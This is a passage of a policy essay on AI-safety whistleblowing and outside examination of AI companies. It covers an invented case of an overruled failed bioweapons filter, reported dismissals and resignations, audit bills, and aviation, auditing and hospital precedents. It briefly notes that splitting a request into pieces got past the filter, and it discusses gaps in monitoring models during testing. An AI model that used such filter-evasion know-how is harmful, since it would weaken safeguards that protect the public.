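The case still shows how much depends on the burden of proof. Suppose a similar executive had warned about a bioweapons filter and sued under SB 53. The short gap between her warning and her dismissal would help her show that the warning contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for discrimination even without the warning. A complaint from the male employee would help the company a great deal if it predated her warning, but it would help her if managers had asked for it afterwards.

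Her colleagues would wait years for that answer and might never get it. Until then, they would know only that someone had objected and then lost her job. Even a justified dismissal can therefore discourage reports, so companies would do well to have someone outside the management chain review any dismissal that follows a safety objection.

### Jacob Coxon's public resignation

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, didn't rely on any of these protections. On 8 September 2026, he posted on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity this decade. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that he had quit after four months to raise the alarm and had given up his equity.

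Several current Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon under their own names, including Evan Hubinger, who had co-written the published review of the company's pilot sabotage report. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, proposing measures that ranged from a mandatory kill switch to a pause in advanced AI development. But one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency.

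A confidential report to an attorney general could not have attracted this much attention in three days. But Coxon's warning was about the whole industry, and he didn't accuse Anthropic of overruling a particular finding. His warning was suitable for Congress and the public, who can debate whether companies should build such systems at all. It would have been poorly suited to a report under SB 53, which must concern a specific danger or a breach of the Act.

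The head of testing, by contrast, has a finding specific enough for an official to check, but if she posted it on X, she would tell attackers that splitting a request into pieces gets it past the filter. If she left out the method, readers would have little reason to believe her over the company. She needs a confidential recipient who understands the tests and can respond within a week, and neither California nor the EU yet guarantees her one.

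## Protected contact between safety staff and outside examiners

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Such organisations often understand a failed safety test better than officials do, and AI companies have begun inviting them to check the companies' work. But employees who talk to these organisations have far less legal protection than those who contact the attorney general.

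### The OpenAI dismissals

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, six days of access, and that critics complained at the time that METR got too little. METR published its findings in late August.

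OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On 9 October it said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It didn't say which messages or documents had broken which rules.

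The day before, the researchers had published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that the company might use them to justify ending METR's work or restricting what auditors could see.

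Korbak said the company told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site *The Information*.

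Little is public about what the three researchers allegedly shared or with whom. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Later in October, reports identified one of the outsiders as Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with him used disappearing messages. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

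Disappearing messages make that claim hard to check. A company has a legitimate interest in knowing whether details of its infrastructure have been shared outside the company, and deleted messages prevent it from finding out. Deletion also hurts the researchers, who can't use the messages to prove that they shared nothing confidential.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also described a situation very close to the invented case. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that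 the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

Casar had written to OpenAI about its security before, and the lawmakers complained that the company's 31 August reply hadn't mentioned those warnings. A more specific question might have led OpenAI to disclose them. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had rejected any recommendation from its Safety and Security Committee. Even that question wouldn't cover a warning that staff gave directly to executives.

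### Why the recipient of a report matters

Under California law, an employee's protection depends heavily on whom she tells. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, said that whistleblowers are protected when they report to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but generally not when they go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside AI safety organisation. SB 53 likewise does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood, because they are neither authorities nor fellow employees.

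Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can't be held liable for giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The Act has no such exception for disclosures to outside evaluators.

In the invented case, the head of testing could therefore send her memo to the attorney general. If she sent the same memo to METR, the company could dismiss her for breaking her confidentiality agreement and might also sue her. That would be true even if the attorney general's staff had nobody who understood bioweapons filters and so would have asked METR for help the next day.

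Bullock said that the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, though this didn't make the dismissals right. There is a good case for his view. Officials have legal duties to protect what they receive, and some can act on it. But anybody can found a safety organisation, and even a sincere one may have poor computer security or employ people who will soon join a competitor. An employee with a legal right to brief any such group could give a method for defeating a filter to people who can't keep it safe.

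The argument is weaker when the company has invited the examiner, because it has already decided that she may see confidential material. The remaining question is whether she sees everything she needs or only what managers choose to show her. She relies on employees to tell her which test to repeat and which log to open, and they will answer narrowly if they can lose their jobs over what they say.

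The OpenAI dispute could have this effect whichever side is right. If Korbak's account is accurate, the company dismissed its contact person for the way he did his job. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its staff still don't know which kinds of message to an auditor would get them dismissed.

A law could protect safety staff's contact with outside examiners without protecting their contact with every safety group. It could cover only examiners appointed by the company or the government, and only information relevant to the examination. The examiner would be legally required to keep the conversations confidential and to log them, and a judge could open the log in a dispute. Employees would then not need disappearing messages, and managers couldn't read the log to find out who had complained.

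Such a law would probably have covered Korbak's work with METR. It might have covered the chats with Greenblatt, depending on their dates and contents, because Redwood also took part in the six-day investigation. Company rules would still govern a private conversation about infrastructure after the investigation ended.

### Boeing employees who approve aircraft for the regulator

Aviation law goes further by giving some employees a formal duty to the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets large manufacturers use their own staff to approve designs and test results on its behalf. Boeing calls these employees authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to judge a design as the FAA would.

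The system came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In its final report of September 2020, the House transportation committee described an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey results don't show how often pressure changed a decision, but the committee also found that some representatives had raised concerns about the MAX inside Boeing without passing them on to the FAA.

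Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. For manufacturers of large airliners, the FAA must now approve representatives individually and assign them advisers. Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid a representative to contact FAA staff. A supervisor can personally face a civil penalty for interfering with a representative's work, for example by harassing her, threatening her, or giving her other duties that conflict with her work for the regulator.

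The same Act created an expert panel to review the system, and the panel reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that they could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that help decide whom the company lays off. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently, much as the surveys at the nuclear regulator did.

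So an employee with a right to call the regulator still isn't independent if her manager sets her pay. An AI law that copied the 2020 Act would also need to take decisions about her bonus, equity and layoff away from the managers whose releases she assesses. A committee of directors could make those decisions and keep a record that an examiner may inspect.

An authorised representative also has influence that the head of testing lacks, because she can withhold an approval the manufacturer needs. California doesn't approve AI models before release, so the head of testing would have no approval to withhold there. Under a licensing system, the regulator could let the head of testing assess the filter on its behalf, and could make the decision itself if she and her managers disagreed. This would save officials a great deal of work, but the survey suggests that they shouldn't treat her signature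 as proof that nobody pressured her to sign.

### Auditors who must report a client

The outside auditor of a listed American company faces a related difficulty because she may discover that the company paying her has broken the law. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out what she must do if that happens.

1. If she finds signs of an illegal act, she works out whether it probably happened. She then tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
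2. The next step applies if the act has a material effect on the accounts and the company doesn't deal with it properly in time. If she expects that failure to make her resign or depart from a standard audit report, she must report her conclusions directly to the board.
3. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and give her a copy of the notice.
4. If she doesn't receive the copy in time, she has one more business day to send her own report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't release her from this duty.

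Only the last two steps have fixed deadlines. The auditor can take as long as is practicable over the first two, so a slow investigation can delay the rest. Once she reports to the SEC, no private party can sue her over what the report says.

Auditors seldom reach that stage. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted 29 such reports between January 1996 and mid-May 2003, or about four a year among thousands of listed companies. That period included the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The count is ambiguous, like the nuclear regulator's low dissent figures. Boards may act quickly because they know the auditor will otherwise have to report, or auditors may avoid reaching the conclusion that would force them to report a paying client.

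The procedure would suit AI releases well with a different trigger. Overruling the memo may be lawful, so a rule about illegal acts wouldn't cover it. The duty should start when an examiner learns of a serious danger that management has decided to leave unresolved.

Suppose that on Monday 8 June an examiner in the invented case heard about the chief executive's decision and reported it to the board. The company would have until 9 June to notify the regulator. If it didn't, the examiner would have to do so by 10 June, five days before the release. The chief executive would know this timetable when he made the decision, so he might prefer to settle the matter with his own safety team.

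### Audits and embedded evaluators in current AI proposals

American policymakers have proposed several kinds of outside examination for AI companies. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the most urgent comes from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

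How freely safety staff can speak to outside examiners depends largely on the contracts companies sign. A company could hire a respected auditor but let her meet only the employees whom managers select, with a lawyer in the room. It could instead promise in the contract that staff may speak to her alone and that it won't punish them for it. Breaking that promise would at least embarrass the company, and a well-drafted contract could let employees enforce the promise.

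The Illinois audit, due from 2028, has a firmer legal basis but checks only compliance. If the framework requires the chief executive to consider the safety team's advice, a dissent record is good evidence that he did. The auditor therefore has a reason to ask for the record, but would not need to say whether he was right to reject the advice.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would add a judgement about whether the company's precautions are good enough. According to *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, an analysis by the think tank FAI, an auditor would certify that a developer follows its own framework. A separate independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, would assess whether the framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk.

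The second requirement would apply to companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, or roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill. They would have to use a verifier at least every six months and give it timely access to unredacted materials, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Those materials should include any dissent record.

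The July bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting a violation, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The sponsors' June draft had prohibited retaliation, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI framework FAQ* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. Under the July version, a verifier could demand the safety team's files, but an engineer who told the verifier which file to demand would have no new protection.

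Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The revision would leave stronger state laws in place, so SB 53's protections for reports to officials would survive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would require government approval before a company can release an advanced model. A verifier's concern would then matter as soon as she raised it, because the company couldn't release the model while officials were still considering the concern.

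Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use. The commerce secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three. They note that the secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after enactment.

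An evaluator with a desk in the building would have met the head of biological safeguards testing long before June. The evaluator might hear about the failed filter over lunch on the day the team found it. Because the evaluator works for the government, that conversation would also be a report to an authority, so existing whistleblower law would be much more likely to protect it. The danger is regulatory capture, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long the inspectors it stations at power plants can stay at the same site.

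Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that the bill would cover developers above 10^25 operations and $500 million in revenue. It would therefore reach capable models below the state laws' threshold. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies periodically. They would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, such as the creation of a biological weapon.

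The 72 hours start when the evaluators complete their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If an evaluator hears about the failed filter on 8 June, during an assessment that ends on 30 June, her deadline would be 3 July, 18 days after the release. She might not have to report at all, because a weak filter that nobody has yet exploited may not count as an imminent risk.

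The department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would give no special weight to the evaluator's opinion. Hashim (2026) criticizes this in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* and adds that evaluators could certify themselves. A court order would halt the model for 45 days, most of the two months the safety team wanted. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's section on overriding state law and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

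The table compares the proposals. "Unclear" marks points that public descriptions of a proposal leave open.

| Proposal | Private interviews with staff? | Access to dissent records? | Whom does the examiner tell? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House deadline | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The developer |
| Illinois audit | Unclear | Probably, if relevant to compliance | Departures go into the audit report | The developer |
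| FRONTIER Act, July version | Unclear | Probably | Commerce Department | The developer |
| MONITOR Act | Unclear | Unclear | Probably the licensing officials | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably | Probably | Her own employer, the government | The government |
| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | Unclear | Commerce Department, if the risk is imminent | The developer may |

In September, ARI and other groups sent the Senate a letter urging it to make audits mandatory and independent. The letter also listed whistleblower protection among other measures that deserve attention (ARI (2026)). Audit requirements and whistleblower protection belong in the same clause, because an auditor with a right to ask questions needs employees who can safely answer them.

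### Interviews without managers present

Nuclear regulation already has a suitable rule. NRC inspectors may consult privately with workers at a licensed site as much as they consider necessary for a thorough inspection. Workers may also approach an inspector privately about a condition they believe caused or contributed to a violation.

A rough calculation with invented figures suggests how much privacy could matter. Suppose a company has 40 safety staff, five of whom know about the failed filter, and an examiner picks ten of the 40 at random and asks each about overruled recommendations. The chance that she picks at least one of the five is about 78 per cent. Each of the five, if asked, has a 50 per cent chance of telling her in private, but only 10 per cent with a manager in the room.

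| Interview | Chance that she learns of the finding | Expected cost of overruling at a loss of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 50 per cent | About $250 million |
| With a manager present | 12 per cent | About $60 million |

The release is worth $100 million, so private interviews would change management's decision and supervised ones wouldn't. This holds even if nobody wrote a memo, because managers can discourage staff from putting findings in writing but can't easily make five people forget a failed test. Interviews are therefore one of the few sources of outside leverage that companies can do little to weaken by avoiding written records.

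Random selection protects the source as well, because being one of ten people who answer the same questions reveals nothing. The examiner should also interview a few people outside the safety team, such as the engineers who run the account monitoring, because they can tell her whether management's answer to the memo was good.

The calculation assumes that the examiner's report can cost the company $500 million. That might be true under a licensing law, or if a large customer reads the report. A private auditor who can only write to the chief executive has much less effect. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports depended on the company's consent, and a company that dislikes an examiner's questions can choose not to invite her back.

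### Who chooses and pays the examiner

Most of these proposals let developers pay the people who examine them. Anthropic's draft would forbid payment that depends on the results, but a developer could still choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. Bullock predicted that, without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." That competition would put auditors who insist on private interviews and dissent records at a disadvantage to those who accept a slide presentation.

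In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. To test a remedy, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random group of plants. Auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. These auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

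The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the method of payment contributed. Measurements of smoke from a chimney are also much easier to repeat than judgements about the chance of a future attack. But an AI regulator could repeat some of an examiner's tests, including the one with requests that users split into pieces, and could interview a few of the same employees.

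The FRONTIER Act moves in this direction by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and letting the government revoke their licences. It leaves the rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding to a Commerce Department official, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong. Those rules could require developers to pay into a common fund and let the department assign the verifiers.

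Random assignment would achieve less in AI than it did in Gujarat, because only a handful of organisations can examine the most capable models and many of their staff know people at the companies. Paying verifiers from a common fund would still help, since a verifier who upset one developer wouldn't lose her income. The department could also require the company to show cause before it replaced a verifier, and interview the outgoing verifier about any findings she couldn't resolve.

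## Conflicts between confidentiality, publication and litigation

If a law applied every design described so far to the same memo, the head of biological safeguards testing would write it knowing that an official might read it within days, the public within months and a jury years later. The most useful sentence for the official might be "I expect somebody to get through this filter within a year," but the company's lawyers would want to remove it because a jury could take it as proof that the company expected the attack. Deleting it would weaken the warning to the official. She could keep it if the law let only the official read the memo, but then the 40 people injured in the later attack might never learn that she wrote it.

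Legislators have faced this choice in transport and medicine, and they have struck different bargains.

### Voluntary reports in aviation

The Aviation Safety Action Program lets airline employees report safety violations to their employer and the FAA without fear of reprisal. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* section bars the FAA from disclosing voluntary safety information if the agency's head finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing it and that the information helps the agency do its job. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* section keeps the programme's reports from the public unless the FAA has removed details that would identify the people and companies involved.

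Both sections restrict what the FAA may release, but neither lets an airline withhold the reports from crash victims. After a Comair aircraft crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people, plaintiffs asked for the airline's reports. Comair argued that without a privilege the programme would "wither and die". Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that the court disagreed because Congress had worried about release to the general public, which didn't include plaintiffs who received the reports under a confidentiality order. The judge told Comair to take its policy argument to the FAA or Congress.

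The FAA, Southwest Airlines and a national pilots' union had filed briefs warning that the ruling could undermine the programme, according to Claims Journal (2008). Congress has since amended the first section and added the second, but neither gives airlines a privilege against plaintiffs.

The programme survived the ruling, contrary to the prediction that it would collapse. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* reported that 73 airlines took part in 2009, the year after the ruling. American and Delta had dropped out, but AVweb describes the programme as a source of friction between airlines and pilots' unions, which is a different problem from lawsuits. The FAA (2022) later counted 62 of 94 airlines taking part. The two totals aren't directly comparable, since airlines merge and close, and neither measures how frank the reports were.

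Protection from punishment may matter more to employees than protection from their employer's opponents in court. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012), published by the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that a new non-punitive programme for air traffic controllers received 8,474 reports in 2010. The most that controllers had sent directly to NASA's confidential reporting system in any one year over a decade was 1,689. Officials at NASA's system also found the new programme's reports more candid and detailed. Publicity for the programme could account for part of the rise. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a review for Congress, likewise found that promised immunity from discipline encouraged participation, while fear of sanctions and the cost of equipment discouraged it.

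It is harder to show that the reports made flying safer. From February 2009 to January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one passenger, but better equipment and training also contributed to that record. The FAA was slow to learn from the reports. *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, investigated a complaint that the programme had accepted a case involving a mechanic's accidental death in El Paso. AVweb reports that the auditors found "potential abuse" and told the FAA to make clear that the programme wasn't an amnesty. They also recommended a central database so that the agency could look for trends.

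### Accident reports that juries cannot read

The law on official crash investigations took a different approach, under which the public can read the report but courts can't use it as evidence. Rosa (2018), in *Federal Accident Investigations*, traces this approach to the 1920s, when the US Commerce Department investigated air crashes. The department kept its findings secret, partly because it feared that plaintiffs would use them to bankrupt the young airlines. It also had no power to compel witnesses, and thought pilots would stop talking if it published what they said.

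In 1931 a plane crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. Investigators found a mechanical defect in every Fokker F-10A and took the aircraft out of passenger service, but the Department of Commerce didn't tell the public why. The outcry led Congress to change the law in 1934 so that the department had to publish the probable cause of every fatal accident and could compel witnesses to testify. In return, nobody could use its reports as evidence in court.

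The modern version covers the National Transportation Safety Board. Under the U.S. Code, no part of a Board report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". Courts have nevertheless long admitted the investigators' factual reports and excluded only the Board's conclusions about the cause. The Board's regulation in the eCFR defines the barred report as the one containing the Board's determinations. Rosa notes that the Board has recently begun to put facts and conclusions in one document, and that in 2018 a federal judge in Louisiana struck out an entire combined report, including ten pages of facts. A law protecting safety recommendations at AI companies should therefore require them to be kept in a separate document from the test results.

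Plaintiffs can win without the official conclusions if they can get the underlying evidence. Rosa writes that the judge in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill litigation excluded all the investigation materials from the trial. BP still agreed to pay more than $20 billion to settle with the federal government and five states.

Railway law provides the closest precedent for a compulsory dissent record. Railroads must report accidents to the government, and the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* section bars plaintiffs from using those reports in damages suits. The government offers this privilege to make the reports more honest, whereas a voluntary programme has to offer one to get reports at all.

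### The patient-safety privilege

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps hospitals' safety analyses from the public and the courts. A hospital can send an analysis of what went wrong to a patient safety organisation, a body that studies errors and advises on preventing them. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (Federal Register, 2008), the rule that put the Act into effect, describes this as a voluntary programme.

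The U.S. Code protects these analyses from subpoenas, discovery, public-records requests and use as evidence. A permitted disclosure doesn't waive the protection. A criminal court can use an analysis only after a judge has read it privately and found that it contains material evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere. The hospital may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

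The Act doesn't protect medical records or other original records, and a hospital can't make an existing document secret by sending a copy to a safety organisation. These limits have caused years of litigation over reports that hospitals write for more than one purpose. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) and *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida refused to let hospitals use the privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required them to keep. An AI company would make the same argument as the hospitals if the law protected some safety documents and not others.

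In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59 per cent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80 per cent of those thought its feedback had helped to prevent harm. But the same office estimated that 27 per cent of Medicare hospital patients suffered harm in October 2008, just before the programme began, and 25 per cent in October 2018. These figures can't isolate the Act's effect, but they rule out a dramatic improvement.

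| Protected material | Does the public see it? | Can injured people use it in court? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary airline reports | Only with identities removed | Yes, if a judge orders disclosure |
| Air accident reports | Yes | The facts, but not the Board's conclusions |
| Hospital safety analyses | Only with identities removed | No |

Critics object that such privileges let companies and officials keep quiet about dangers they know of, as the Commerce Department did with the Fokkers. *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (2023), an article by lawyers for crash victims, argues that important facts often come out first in discovery, even after a public investigation. These lawyers earn their living from such cases, but the dispute over Meta's research supports their claim. The strongest case is for a privilege that protects people's conclusions but leaves the evidence open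 to discovery, because victims can then still find out what the company knew.

### Selective waiver

A company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone. It may therefore hesitate to show a regulator a lawyer's comments on a draft safety memo, because private plaintiffs could then demand them. Under selective waiver, the company could show the comments to the regulator and still withhold them from those plaintiffs.

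In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), one federal appeals court accepted that a company can give privileged documents to the government without losing the privilege against others. Nearly all the other appeals courts have rejected this idea, including the one that covers California, in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). They reason mainly that privilege exists so clients can speak frankly to their lawyers, and that a client who has chosen to share the advice with the government no longer needs that protection. Congress has made an exception for banks, which can share privileged documents with their supervisors and keep the privilege against others.

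Under California's evidence code, a disclosure waives privilege only if it is made without coercion, so a company that filed a document because a statute required it would have a good argument that it had not waived privilege. But statutes rarely require companies to hand over privileged documents. A clause stating that disclosure does not waive privilege is useful because it removes an excuse for withholding such documents.

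Colorado wrote such a clause into its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) let the attorney general demand documentation from developers, and risk policies and impact assessments from businesses that used their systems. If the documents contained privileged information, "the disclosure does not constitute a waiver of the privilege or protection". The public couldn't obtain the documents under the state's open-records law.

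The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) postponed the Act from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and left the non-waiver clause unchanged. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the clause, along with the impact assessments and the special power to demand documents.

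The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, so the old clause formally remains law for a few more weeks. It has probably never protected any documents, because a federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement of the original Act on 27 April, as LexBlog reports, two months before its duties were due to begin.

The clause would have had limited effect on a case like the hypothetical one, even in a law about catastrophic risk. It preserved existing privileges, and a memo from safety staff to executives is not normally privileged. Federal courts also apply their own privilege rules to federal claims, so a state can't guarantee that its privileges will apply there.

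### The invented case under California law

The timelines below apply the law as of December 2026 to the invented dates, as if the AI Office already had its enforcement powers in June. The attack happens on 15 December, six months after the release.

| Date | What must somebody write? | Who learns what? | What can they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Nothing; the team chooses to write its memo | Managers learn that the filter failed | Delay the release, or not |
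| 8 June | Nothing, unless the company's framework promises a reply | The team learns that the chief executive has rejected its advice | Covered employees can report the danger to the attorney general |
| 15 June | A transparency report with a summary of the tests | The public learns that a safeguard has a weakness, but not that the testers wanted a delay | Customers can ask questions; the attorney general can sue if the report is misleading |
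| 30 December | Perhaps an incident report | The Office of Emergency Services may learn of the attack | Pass the report to other agencies |
| 2027 or later | Answers and documents in a lawsuit | The victims' lawyers may find the memo | Seek damages |

California's law fails on 8 June because it doesn't require the company to record the decision or tell anyone about it. The outcome then depends on whether an employee calls the attorney general, who would have a week to understand the problem and persuade a judge that the company was breaking some law.

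SB 53's wording leaves it unclear whether the company had to file an incident report. The Act requires one when harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The attack injured 40 people, so the company could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialised and it had nothing to report. The state might reply that the risk was catastrophic even though the outcome was smaller, but no court has settled the point.

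If the safety team was wrong and account monitoring would have stopped the attacker, California's approach works well, because the model goes on sale on time and nobody is hurt. But since the law leaves the decision to management, it provides no way to check whether management decided well or was just lucky.

### The invented case under EU law

| Date | What must somebody write? | Who learns what? | What can they do? |
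|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 June | A safety report, if the company signed the Code of Practice | The AI Office learns why the company considers the risk acceptable | Ask questions |
| 8 to 17 June | Nothing, but an employee may send an anonymous report | The AI Office learns of the objection and acknowledges the report by 17 June | Investigate |
| From 15 June | Answers to any formal request | The AI Office learns of the memo if it asks about rejected advice | Test the model, order repairs, restrict or withdraw the model, or impose a fine for a breach |
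| 30 December | A serious-incident report, under the Code's 15-day limit for serious injuries | The AI Office learns of the attack | Use the same powers |
| 2027 or later | Whatever evidence a court orders the company to disclose | The victims may learn of the memo | Seek compensation |

The AI Office could do far more than California's officials, and the Code has no threshold of 50 casualties. But the safety report needn't mention the objection, so without a tip from an employee, officials have no particular reason to ask about it before the release.

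European victims would have an easier case if the company had released the model after 9 December 2026, because the new strict liability rules would then apply.

If the safety team is wrong, the main danger in Europe is a slow investigation of a harmless model. The maximum fine is so large that the company might voluntarily restrict the model during the investigation.

### A combined design

A combined law could borrow the separation of facts from conclusions in air accident reports and apply it to a compulsory record.

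1. The company must create a dissent record when management rejects a written recommendation about catastrophic risk, or when it plans to release a model despite a test result beyond a set threshold.
2. It files the record with the regulator within one business day and waits ten business days before release. The regulator can extend the wait by up to 30 days.
3. Ninety days after release, the company publishes a short summary that the dissenter has approved, with management's answer.
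4. Plaintiffs in damages suits can't obtain or use the recommendation, management's reply or the summary. They can obtain the test logs and question witnesses about what the tests showed. Regulators and prosecutors can use everything.
5. Filing doesn't waive any privilege that covers a lawyer's advice.
6. The company loses the protection in rule 4 if it conceals, alters or falsifies the record.

The summary can wait until 90 days after release because the regulator has already had a chance to act. The delay also gives engineers time to fix a failed biological filter, since even a vague statement that it failed may encourage attackers to look for the weakness.

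Under Rule 6, victims need a way to prove that a record was concealed even though they aren't allowed to see it. A judge can privately compare the regulator's dated copy with the company's version, and if the regulator never received a record, it can certify that to the court. The victims could then use any internal document about the objection, and the presumption proposed earlier for missing records would apply.

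The bar in rule 4 removes some of the deterrent, so it is justified only if it leads staff to write down enough additional findings. Suppose that each written finding the company overrules exposes it to an expected cost of $150 million from the regulator's intervention. In the earlier litigation example, a written memo had a 3 per cent chance of hurting the company in court. At a loss of $500 million, that risk adds $15 million to the expected cost, and the bar is worthwhile if it leads staff to write down at least 10 per cent more findings. At a loss of $12.1 billion, the size of Meta's guaranteed settlement, the risk adds $363 million, and staff would have to write down 3.4 times as many findings. That is impossible if they already record more than about three in ten. The true loss of deterrence would be smaller, because victims could still use the test logs, but lawmakers should be reluctant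 to grant a broad privilege where large verdicts are likely.

The combined timeline depends on whether the safety team was right.

| Date | If the team is right | If the team is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The company files the memo and its reply | The same |
| 10 to 22 June | Officials repeat the test and find that account monitoring misses most simulated attackers | Officials find that monitoring catches 95 of 100 before they get useful help |
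| 23 June | The regulator extends the wait | The company releases the model, eight days late |
| 23 July | The extension ends and the company may release the model | The model has been on sale for a month |
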